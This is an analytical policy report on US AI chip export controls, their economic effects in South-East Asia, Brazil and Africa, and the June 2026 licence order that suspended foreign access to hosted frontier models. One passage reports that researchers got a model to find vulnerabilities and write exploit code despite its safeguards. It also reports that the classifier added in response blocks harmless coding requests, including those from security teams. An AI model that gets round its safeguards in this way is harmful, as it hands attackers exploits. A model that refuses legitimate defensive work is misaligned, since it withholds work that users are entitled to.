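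BIS excludes computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop, if the supplier files a report. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. Katten warns that the preamble contradicts the exclusion by suggesting that even recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days. Chips inside the United States are outside the control because no one has exported them. As written, the rule would allow a Chinese company to rent 1,000 H100s in Texas without a licence but require one for the same service from Nairobi.

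### The 50% test

BIS also now interprets its 2023 control on sales to companies from embargoed countries more broadly than many firms had. That control requires a licence for chips sent anywhere "for an entity" from Macau or a D:5 country. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS says the phrase has always included chips in someone else's data centre if such a company bought them, directly or indirectly, or uses more than half of the centre's total compute. This test has no minimum size.

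Data centres that served Chinese tenants in the belief that renting was legal may therefore have broken the law for up to three years, and BIS advises them to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable", which seems fair, given that BIS had twice said that cloud services were not exports. The dispute is mostly about the past, because a company ordering chips today has notice of how BIS reads the control and would take a considerable risk by relying on the old opinions.

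### Customer checks

A chip supplier cannot avoid the rules by not asking who will use its chips. In export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is very likely. BIS expects suppliers to collect information about how a data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the centre cannot or will not answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

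These checks affect data centres in every country that wants American chips, including countries that need no licence. A data centre in Nairobi has to ask a local start-up about its shareholders, and may have to ask what the start-up's own customers do. BIS also counts compute rented by a company from an unrestricted country if the company trains models for a restricted country or provides models to one. If a Kenyan developer hosts a chatbot for a bank in Kinshasa, some of the compute it rents could therefore count, though it is unclear how much.

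Large cloud companies already have staff who screen customers. A small operator in Nairobi would have to hire someone, pay for a screening service or turn away customers whose ownership is hard to trace. Turning them away may be the cheapest option, because losing one customer costs less than losing the supply of chips.

### A Congolese firm renting chips in Kenya

Suppose a company in Kinshasa rents 16 H100s in a Nairobi data centre to train a Lingala speech model. Kenya is in none of the restricted groups, so the centre can normally buy H100s without a licence. But the Democratic Republic of the Congo is under an American arms embargo, so the customer counts as restricted.

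Its 16 chips amount to 256,000 TPP, about 2% of the threshold. If the company is the centre's only restricted customer and the centre is large, neither needs a licence for the rental. The centre must still identify the company's owners, because its suppliers will ask.

The answer may change if the centre also rents 745 H100s to a Chinese company. Neither customer exceeds the threshold alone, but their combined 761 chips are just over it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule is unclear on whether a data centre must add separate restricted customers together. If it must, the Congolese company's two servers would create a licence requirement for the whole arrangement, and the operator's cheapest way to avoid it would be to drop the smaller customer.

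In a data centre with only 24 H100s, the Congolese company would use two-thirds of the chips. A supplier that knew this when it shipped them would need a licence under the 50% test, even though the whole centre has a thirtieth of the compute that the new threshold allows. Officials would probably presume that the licence should be refused, as they do for direct sales to companies from embargoed countries. A Chinese company renting 1,000 chips in a centre of 10,000 would instead get a case-by-case review under the new control.

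The Congolese company could avoid the 50% test by moving to a bigger centre. Owning chips would be harder. Setting up a Kenyan subsidiary to buy them would not help, because its parent would still be in Kinshasa, whereas a Kenyan-owned company could buy the same server without a licence. Moving the headquarters to Nairobi might take the company out of the restricted category, but if its owners stayed in Kinshasa, the customer checks would still flag it.

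The rule allows most of what a small Congolese developer would want to do, as long as it rents from a large operator willing to accept it. This dependence is a foreseeable result of using the embargo list to define risk. The list works reasonably well for weapons, but it puts a Lingala speech project and a Chinese frontier laboratory in the same category of customer, distinguished only by the number of chips. BIS could remove most of the problem by adding a minimum size to the 50% test and stating that small customers do not count towards the threshold.

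### Chip designers, company listings and pending bills

The rule also affects companies that design chips and pay a foreign factory to make them. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips for data centres, which are subject to any licence requirement that applies to such chips. The rule removes two ways to rebut that presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is in group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or one of the five newly controlled countries. A Brazilian or Vietnamese start-up that designs an advanced chip for TSMC to make will now generally need approved or authorised status from BIS. Few companies in developing countries design such chips, but the change makes it harder to escape dependence on Nvidia by building an alternative.

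BIS also acts against individual companies by putting them on the Entity List. It added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand with effect from 23 November 2026, according to a digest of recent rules on the page of PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025). These listings are connected with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. A listing does not change the rules for other companies in the same country, so it is much narrower than a licence requirement for the whole country. Until 10 January 2027, BIS is holding back a rule that would extend such listings to some companies' affiliates.

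Congress may go further, since its leaders plan to add chip bills to the annual defence package. The Chip Security Act would require a way of verifying where an exported chip is, which could let officials detect smuggling without requiring a licence from every buyer in a country. The Remote Access Security Act would give the government explicit power over rented compute, which would remove much of the doubt created by BIS's earlier opinions.

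## What chip controls do in countries that are not their target

As of 5 December 2026, the November rule has been in force for 16 days. Nobody has yet measured its effect on investment or growth, so the evidence consists of share prices, bank forecasts, paused deals and ministers' statements. Most of it comes from Malaysia, which has built more data-centre capacity than its neighbours.

### Malaysia's exposure

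Malaysia has approved RM385.7 billion (US$95 billion) of data-centre investment since 2021, according to Latiff and Kok's Reuters article *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump*. That figure is planned spending over several years. In November only 55 of the 117 approved data centres were operating, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026).

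On 17 November, the day after the announcement, shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, which build data-centre infrastructure, fell nearly 20%. YTL Power, which works with Nvidia, fell nearly 10%, and another 10.4% on 26 November after reports that Nvidia had stopped server shipments, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026). The main Malaysian index rose by more than 1.2% that day, which suggests that investors expected the damage to stay within the industry. There had been other bad news the week before, when a scandal broke over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, the cloud company under investigation for diverting chips.

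The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated on 19 November that, in the worst case, the curbs could take 0.19 percentage points off the country's growth in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That case assumes a six-month disruption to data-centre operations and the postponement of a quarter of the capacity now under construction. Malaysia's economy produces roughly RM2 trillion a year, so the loss would be about RM4 billion.

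The figure is small partly because the most expensive parts of a data centre come from abroad. GDP counts what a country produces, so an imported server adds as much to imports as to investment, and the two cancel out. If the server never arrives, Malaysia's GDP loses the construction work, rent, wages and electricity sales that would have come with it, but not the price of the server. CIMB's figure also covers a single year, so it would miss later losses from projects that moved to another country for good.

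Malaysian builders have some protection from chip controls. Data-centre construction contracts in the country reached a record RM18.2 billion in 2026, and analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect the controls to have little effect on the builders they follow, whose clients are mainly American companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

### Stopped shipments and cautious lenders

Nvidia told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro, which build its chips into servers, to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times story that CNA republished as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. The story's sources did not name Brazil and did not know whether the halt was temporary. On 5 December, Thailand Business News' *Washington Chip Curbs Freeze Global Server Shipments* (2026) described the halt as global, but Nvidia had not confirmed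 this.

Nvidia's halt goes further than the rule, which only requires a licence. The company's caution makes sense, because shipping to the wrong customer risks heavy penalties, while waiting only causes a delay. But for as long as the halt lasts, it affects a buyer in Jakarta the same way a ban would.

Confusion about the rule made things worse. The licence requirement for new chips started immediately, and the 90-day deadline applies only to data centres that already supply large amounts of compute to restricted customers. Several news reports wrongly said that every operator had 90 days to get a licence. An executive at a cloud provider complained that nobody knew how to apply for one "while the 90-day clock is ticking".

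Lenders have also slowed down. An executive at a Kuala Lumpur bank told The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) that his bank had put new deals on hold and that clarity might take three to six months. Bankers stopped issuing about US$500 million of credit for a project by Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to serve ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Two data-centre companies, DayOne and Firmus, have paused plans to list their shares.

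An earlier American chip rule held up project awards by six to seven months, an analyst told The Edge Malaysia, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*. That is a rough guide to how long this delay could last. But an analyst at RHB Investment Bank expects chip orders for Malaysian centres that are already under construction or close to awarding contracts to remain largely intact for the next six to 12 months.

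### Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

Chip controls put less existing data-centre capacity at risk in Indonesia than in Malaysia, but Indonesia may lose more of its future growth. Its data centres have a capacity of about 580 megawatts, compared with about 3,000 in Malaysia, and the Indonesian government wants 1,300 megawatts by 2027–28, according to Jawa Pos' *Wamen Nezar* (2026). An investment category made up mostly of data centres attracted US$10.7 billion from January to September, or 12.7% of all investment in the country, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chip diplomacy* (2026). The editorial warns that Indonesia could become "collateral damage" in a contest over which it has little control.

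On 27 November Indonesia's digital minister, Meutya Hafid, announced three steps: a common position across ministries, stricter enforcement with checks on data-centre customers, and talks with Washington about licences. She said that most AI services Indonesians use fall outside the rule, according to Jawa Pos' *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026). This reassures people who use AI services, but not companies that want to run AI locally. A researcher at the Jakarta think tank CELIOS expects investors to postpone final decisions or build in small stages, according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*.

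Indonesia's applications may also start at a disadvantage. BIS considers how well a country's own export controls work, and Indonesia has no dedicated system, only scattered customs and trade laws, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. Thailand has a system but has not fully implemented it. Malaysia's is stronger, and since July 2025 the country has required a permit to send powerful American AI chips abroad, as Bernama's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres* reported at the time. Analysts hoped this would placate Washington, but it did not keep Malaysia off the list.

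Kirida Bhaopichitr, Thailand's vice minister for commerce, warned that new projects might not be completed if they fail to get American approval for chips, though she thought existing data centres would be less affected, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* (2026). Companies at a Bangkok industry conference told Taiwan's Central News Agency that some potential investments were already on hold. The Thai head of Telehouse, a Japanese-owned data-centre company, expected no direct effect.

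In 2024 Thailand already had 2,870 megawatts of data-centre capacity in the pipeline but only about 350 in operation, according to Mondaq's *Thailand Data Center Entry Kit*. In July 2026 the government began to require a bank guarantee of 4.5 million baht for every megawatt of electricity that a large data centre reserves, to stop companies hoarding power and reselling it. It had also slowed its review of new projects, according to The Nation Thailand's *Thailand tightens data centre rules as AI demand grows* (2026). If Thai construction slows in 2027, the chip rule will therefore be only one of the causes. Supparat, vice-chair of the Thai data-centre association, told Central News Agency that companies still have time to look for customers outside China because the government has only just begun to allocate electricity.

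Ryan Fedasiuk, who supports the rule, called Brazil "the outlier" in an interview with Hindustan Times (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*), and suggested that its loose rules on disclosing who owns a company might explain the listing. The American government says it listed Brazil because of the rapid growth of Brazilian data centres and the presence of Huawei's cloud business, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). It does not accuse Brazil of deliberately diverting chips. The Brazilian government has set up a task force under two ministers to measure the effect, and points out that the rule requires permission but prohibits nothing. Neither the Brazilian government nor ABES, the association of Brazilian software companies, has estimated the cost, which will depend on how quickly BIS decides on applications.

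### Local operators, universities and national projects

The heaviest burden falls on non-American organisations that want their own chips. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, says these include telecoms firms, research institutes and national AI projects. He expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months. Customers who rent from an American cloud company will notice much less, he says, so people in the region can keep using AI, but the controls hurt "the ambition to be the place where the computing sits".

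ABES says that the exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States could create unequal competition and affect universities and research centres. The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’* reports a similar view from DBS, a Singapore bank, which expects cloud operators without American owners to be affected most.

Chip controls can also affect how data-centre landlords, which buy no chips themselves, choose their tenants. Digital Realty, an American company that rents out data-centre space, is choosing tenants for a new building in Singapore and may favour those that can import chips more easily. A landlord in Johor, the Malaysian state with about 60% of the country's data centres, has the same reason to prefer Microsoft, which can import chips more easily than a local start-up.

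Licensing also costs small buyers more per chip. BIS charges no fee, but an applicant needs lawyers and staff to document the end use and the owners. If that cost US$20,000, it would add about 8% to the price of eight H100s at US$30,000 each, and less than 0.01% to an order for 8,000.

Singtel, Singapore's largest telecoms company, had already installed 4 of the 6 megawatts planned for its public-sector AI service. It will apply for licences for the rest and expects the new US rule to have little effect, according to The Straits Times' *Data centre REITs, related stocks slide as US imposes new rule*. A project in Indonesia that had not yet bought its first servers would be in a much weaker position.

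President Trump may yet reduce the value of the American exemption. On 20 November he threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, according to The Jakarta Post's *Trump vows to punish US firms building data centers abroad* (2026), though he has not yet imposed one. If he did so while the licence rule stayed in force, Malaysia could lose American investment as well as Chinese customers.

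### Demand that earlier controls sent abroad

Some of what these countries stand to lose from the November rule came from earlier American controls, which led Chinese companies to rent chips in South-East Asia. Fedasiuk, citing the White House, says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Without any controls, much of this compute would probably have been in China.

The size of the windfall is uncertain. Analysts estimate that Chinese demand accounts for 30–45% of Malaysian data-centre capacity, according to The Business Times' *Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres*. Malaysia's central bank governor said that only 13% of the 120 companies in the industry were Chinese, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia says growth stronger than expected but AI risks loom* (2026), but the number of companies is a poor measure of capacity. Industry and government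 sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance alone leases about 90% of computing capacity in Johor, which is hard to reconcile with either figure. A source close to DayOne said that TikTok used DayOne's centres for ordinary processors, which the rule does not restrict. The trade ministry is still collecting customer information from operators, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), so it does not have the data to settle the matter.

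Some of the planned capacity may have been speculative. A former manager of a Malaysian project told The Straits Times that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen". He said operators, hoping for Chinese demand, had reserved far more electricity than they needed so that they could lock in its price. The country loses little when a project of that kind is cancelled.

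The windfall argument is a good answer to complaints about lost Chinese business, but not to the complaint from ABES. A Brazilian university was not profiting from displaced Chinese demand, and it now needs a licence for chips it could buy without one in October. The rule could have required licences only for large data centres that serve Chinese companies, as the control on rented compute already does in every other country.

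The governments' promises to comply are weak evidence that chip controls do them little harm. Malaysia's second finance minister said "We will comply", and the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators who would not follow American rules to leave the country. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, investing about RM60 billion compared with China's RM38 billion, and Malaysian data centres depend on American chips. A government in that position would probably comply even with a rule that hurt it badly.

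### Electricity, finance and skills in poorer countries

Buyers in Kenya, Nigeria and most other African countries generally need no licence for an H100, yet these countries have very few. In 2024 the United Nations Development Programme publicised a survey by Zindi, an African network of data scientists, which found that only about 5% of the continent's AI practitioners had the compute they needed. This shortage must be due mostly to causes other than export law.

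Unreliable electricity makes chips more expensive to use. A chip that costs US$30,000 and lasts five years costs about US$0.68 per hour, excluding electricity, if it runs continuously. If the grid supplies power for only half the day, the same chip costs about US$1.37 per hour of use. A generator can fill the gap, but diesel power is expensive and the generator needs maintenance.

A university that borrowed US$240,000 for eight H100s and repaid it over five years would pay about US$55,000 a year at 5% interest and US$72,000 at 15%, a rate that many African borrowers would consider normal. It would also need an engineer to keep the cluster running, and engineers with those skills can often earn much more abroad or by working remotely for a foreign company. A buyer faces each of these obstacles before applying for a licence.

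### When a chip limit binds

An export limit binds, meaning that it actually reduces what someone buys, only when it is lower than every other limit the buyer faces. Leaving skills aside, the number of chips a buyer ends up with is

n = min(L, B / p, E / e)

where L is the number the law allows, B is the budget, p is the cost per chip, E is the available electrical power and e is the power each chip needs. Suppose a Nairobi university has US$500,000 and 20 kilowatts to spare. At US$30,000 and about 1.3 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the server, its budget allows 16 chips and its power supply 15. The small-order exception in the 2025 rule would have let it buy about 1,700 a year, so the legal limit would have made no difference.

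Actual holdings and plans in Africa point the same way for everyone except the largest commercial buyers:

| Buyer | Chips | TPP | Share of the 2025 rule's yearly exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| University with one server | 8 H100s | 128,000 | 0.5% |
| South Africa's national computing centre | 30 V100s | 60,000 | 0.2% |
| Cassava's first stage in South Africa | 3,000 (counted as H100s) | 48 million | 178% |

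The 30 V100s made up the GPU cluster of the Centre for High Performance Computing in Cape Town, which serves researchers across the country. The controls do not cover chips that weak. Cassava Technologies, a telecoms and data-centre company that operates across Africa, announced its plan in March 2025. The plan would have exceeded the exception's limit, but its 3,000 chips would have used only about 6% of South Africa's three-year allowance. Cassava also planned to install about 12,000 chips over three to four years in data centres in several other countries. Even if all 12,000 had gone to one country, they would have used about a quarter of that country's allowance.

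The same allowance, equal to about 49,000 H100s, would have been very tight in Malaysia. That many chips draw roughly 63 megawatts, about 2% of Malaysia's present data-centre capacity. Much of that capacity does not run AI, and large American cloud companies could have built beyond the limit under their special status. Even so, the limit would have stopped Malaysian companies almost at once, although Kenya could not have reached it.

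The 2025 quotas therefore threatened middle-income countries with data-centre industries much more than poor ones. The rules in force today depend much more on where a buyer is than on how many chips it wants. For a buyer in Kinshasa or Port-au-Prince, the limit L is zero unless officials depart from their presumption of refusal. Among poor countries, the controls do the most direct harm to buyers in those under an American arms embargo, although most of these buyers would lack the electricity and money for many chips anyway.

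Countries not on the list could even gain. DBS expects investment to move towards places and operators that face fewer obstacles, so a data-centre company might choose Nairobi over Johor. But Fedasiuk says the American government might want to look at other markets later.

### Chinese chips as a replacement

In 2025 critics warned that the controls would push countries towards China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made this argument against the AI Diffusion Rule in February. Microsoft sells cloud services in the middle-tier countries, so it had a commercial reason to give this warning, though the warning could still be right. In July, when the Commerce Department was drafting limits on Malaysia and Thailand, the head of the Thai technology company SVOA said that Thailand might have to shift to Chinese technology if it lost access to Nvidia's chips, according to Bangkok Post's *Jitters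 over ban on AI chip exports*.

Washington dropped both measures before they took effect, so nobody could test the prediction. The November rule is the first test, and so far none of the five governments has announced a move to Chinese chips. Indonesia has chosen "dialogue", Thailand wants to discuss supplies with Washington, and Singapore is negotiating trusted access for its companies.

Limited supply is the main reason to doubt that Chinese chips could fill the gap soon. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the processing performance of an H100, which would be good enough to run most open-weight models. But a forecast that Anthropic cites puts Huawei's total output in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's, and Chinese laboratories are short of chips themselves. The Thai manager of a Chinese contractor told Central News Agency that some data-centre owners in Thailand wanted to sell but might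 find no buyers, because their centres could not get enough computing power. This suggests that Huawei could not supply them.

Using Chinese chips also carries political risks. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, and the government distanced itself from it within days. The same month, BIS warned that anyone using Ascend chips risked breaking American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. Huawei's cloud business in Brazil also counted against the country in its listing.

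The warning may still come true. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research expects Chinese companies to put more money and engineers into their own chips as they lose rented compute. Shares in SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, rose 7% on the day South-East Asian data-centre stocks fell. If Chinese factories make more chips than Chinese companies need, the surplus will probably go first to countries where American licences are slow or unavailable. For now, countries are adopting Chinese models much faster than Chinese chips, and a ministry in Kampala or Cairo can run Alibaba's Qwen on Nvidia hardware.

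## Hosted access as a substitute, and the cut-off of June 2026

A common response to concerns about how the controls affect developing countries is that these countries don't need their own weights or chips, because they can use the best models over the internet. A start-up in Nairobi can call the same Claude or GPT model as a bank in New York, for the same price. If that access is good enough, limits on open-weight models and chips do poorer countries little harm.

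The most obvious advantage of hosted access is its lower cost. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on linked groups of at least 64 AI chips. At the US$2.50 an hour assumed earlier for an H100, 64 chips would cost about US$115,000 for 30 days, regardless of use. Anthropic charges US$50 per million output tokens for its best public model, so an organisation that generated two million tokens a month would pay US$100, plus a smaller charge for its prompts. Prices for a given level of ability also keep falling. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI said its mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra was competitive with its earlier flagship, GPT-5.5, at half the price.

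Supporters of the controls also value hosted models because users can't remove their safeguards, as they can with a downloaded model. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, runs alongside classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and replies. When they block a request, an older model answers instead. A poorer country could therefore get most of the benefit of a frontier model without adding much to the risk of misuse.

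All of this assumes that access will continue. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop it within hours.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for finding and repairing software flaws under a programme called Project Glasswing. Three days later the Commerce Department informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either version, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.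 Its older models stayed available.

Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The order applied to the company that supplied the model, so a developer in Jakarta gained no protection by buying access to the model through Amazon.

Officials acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks said the method made a cyber weapon workable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic had an obvious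 interest in reaching that conclusion, but if it is right, the order kept foreign users from an ability that any attacker could download. Tech Policy Press also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for foreign access, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
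| 26 June | The department lets certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to a small group |
| 30 June | The department lifts the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

OpenAI received a request, rather than an order, to limit its preview of GPT-5.6. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that the administration approved the customers for the preview. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government, and added that such a process should not become the long-term default. The limit applied to Americans as well as foreigners. The department approved the public launch after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday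 after a delay forced by the U.S. government*.

The direct damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few products can have depended on it, and it was unavailable for about 18 days. A clinic that used an older Claude model to sort patients' messages would have been unaffected. The cut-off is better evidence of what a government can do than of how losing hosted AI altogether would affect a poorer country.

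Fable 5 also came back with tighter restrictions. Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic says it also blocks more coding and debugging requests that are harmless. This particularly affects defenders. A security team at a Kenyan bank using Fable 5 to look for flaws in the bank's own software may have its request blocked, because the classifiers cannot distinguish its purpose from an attacker's. Mythos 5 is the version meant for such work, and foreign organisations found it much harder to get.

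### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence and takes effect without public notice or consultation. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's own regulations let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The letter applied these powers to every foreign person, whatever their country, so the licence requirement covered a student in Nairobi, for example. The law firm knows of no earlier case in which the department used the powers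 this broadly.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things that the department might have been controlling:

- Weights are the easiest to treat as technology subject to export law, but ordinary users never receive them.
- Some outputs, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology, which would justify blocking those outputs.
- Access to the running model is the hardest to fit into the law, because the United States had not usually treated foreign use of American online software as an export.

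Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the government might defend controlling access by arguing that distillation lets a user rebuild part of the model, so that giving access amounts to handing over the technology. The essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. The regulations do not treat showing a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that computers run as an export, even though a skilled person could laboriously reconstruct from it the source code that programmers write and read.

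A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. The department lifted the order a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on that argument. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, which would extend export law to the remote use of controlled American technology. If Congress attaches the act to the defence package, a future order like June's might be easier to defend, provided that the model itself counts as controlled technology.

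### What foreign users can use now

The United States no longer requires a licence for a person in Kenya or Indonesia to use Fable 5. The letter of 30 June removed the requirement for both models, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that this settled only those two cases, and the department could send a similar letter about any later model. The executive order of 2 June set up only voluntary testing before release, and there were no binding standards for releasing such models when GPT-5.6 launched.

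Access to the less restricted models depends on approval. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was working with the US government to extend Mythos to international partners. Late that month, Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models* reported that Anthropic had opened Project Glasswing to Indian companies only days before the cut-off. It also reported that India had begun to regain access after the letter of 26 June, but Anthropic described the organisations approved that day as American.

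The chip rule of 19 November does not control ordinary use of a hosted model, but it counts compute used to supply models to restricted companies towards its threshold of 12 million TPP, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A provider serving many companies in China or the Democratic Republic of the Congo from Malaysia might therefore have to get a licence or run the model in the United States.

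A second cut-off might also fall more heavily on foreigners. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from Americans only because it could not sort its users by nationality, and Americans' complaints added to the pressure to restore it. Providers have since gained reasons to identify their customers, such as preventing distillation, for which they use identity checks. A company that could separate users by nationality could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans.

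### Reactions abroad and the figures from OpenRouter

Five days after the order, G7 leaders and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI met in Evian, France. President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, it would hurt both the economies that relied on American AI and the companies that sold it. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi also raised the danger of depending on AI that a foreign government can switch off, according to Silicon Canals. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that the leaders discussed letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced models. Such an arrangement would help governments with the influence to negotiate a place in it, and most developing countries were not at the meeting.

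Chinese developers benefited from the timing of the order. Days later, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, and its shares rose by as much as 48%, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026). Chinese state media contrasted American restriction with Chinese openness. American government evaluators judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to a Claude model released about six months earlier, a rough measure of what a user would lose by switching.

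Some reports say that the cut-off drove developers towards open models, and cite traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. The National Law Review puts the share of Chinese models at about 61% in the middle of the year.

These figures are weak evidence of the cut-off's effect. The order came in the last three weeks of the six months they cover, and Dawn itself says that open models were already gaining because closed ones had become expensive. OpenRouter's customers are developers who want to switch between models easily, so they are likely to react sooner than a ministry with a yearly contract. The service also counts tokens rather than money, which gives more weight to cheap models. Weekly figures by country from before and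 after 12 June would be a much better test.

Most developers who call DeepSeek through OpenRouter are also still using hosted access, though they gain a choice of hosts.

### Open weights as insurance

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national defence against cyberattacks, and that countries without a frontier developer now know they can lose it. They cite Costa Rica, which declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals attacked its government's computers. Such countries cannot train a frontier model themselves, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend an open-weight model as a fallback that no government can switch off.

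They also see a weakness in this insurance. The United States could restrict which foreign open-weight models American and allied companies may use, and China could stop its companies publishing the best ones. One government might then control both a country's main supply and its fallback. After their paper appeared, China proposed export licences for weights in October, which made the danger of a Chinese restriction much more concrete. The National Law Review also warns that companies doing business in America could break American export rules by working with a Chinese model in certain ways.

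Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open-weight model as well. They say organisations should store lawfully obtained weights on their own machines, own enough computing power to run them, and regularly practise switching over. They estimate that doing this for a government's most important systems would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

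Storing a model's weights is cheap, since even Kimi K3, when compressed, fits on a single ordinary hard disk. Running a model is far more expensive, and a country that has to buy new chips may need an American export licence. A poor country can reduce the cost by choosing a small model such as SEA-LION v4.5, because a fallback only has to keep essential services going until the main supply returns.

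A fallback may be much weaker for defence against cyberattacks. In July, British and American government evaluators had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, and it completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got that performance from them. The gap matters most to organisations with access to a model like Mythos, which few organisations in developing countries have.

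Hosted access could be cut off again. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works, and OpenAI's limited preview, two weeks after the order, modestly supports that view. However, access returned within weeks of the June cut-off, and American companies need foreign customers. That need probably protects large markets better than small ones, because a company would lose little revenue by leaving Uganda. A backup to hosted access is worth paying for in services that could not stop for a few weeks, but is hard to justify for most others.

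### Limits that existed before June

People in Cuba, Iran and the other countries that American providers do not serve never had the access that others lost. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve companies that are more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported places such as China, wherever they operate. For example, a Chinese phone maker's subsidiary in Nairobi cannot use Claude, while a Kenyan-owned competitor can.

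Payment can be an obstacle even where the service is available, because providers usually charge a bank card in US dollars. In 2022 several Nigerian banks cut the foreign spending limit on local-currency cards to US$20 a month, the price of one ChatGPT Plus subscription. The naira lost about two-thirds of its value against the dollar between early 2023 and mid-2024, so a bill fixed in dollars came to cost about three times as much in naira. Providers can remove some of these barriers, as OpenAI did in India in August 2025, when it introduced a cheaper subscription at 399 rupees (about US$4.50) a month and accepted payment through the country's instant-payment system. Such changes help app users more than developers who need the API.

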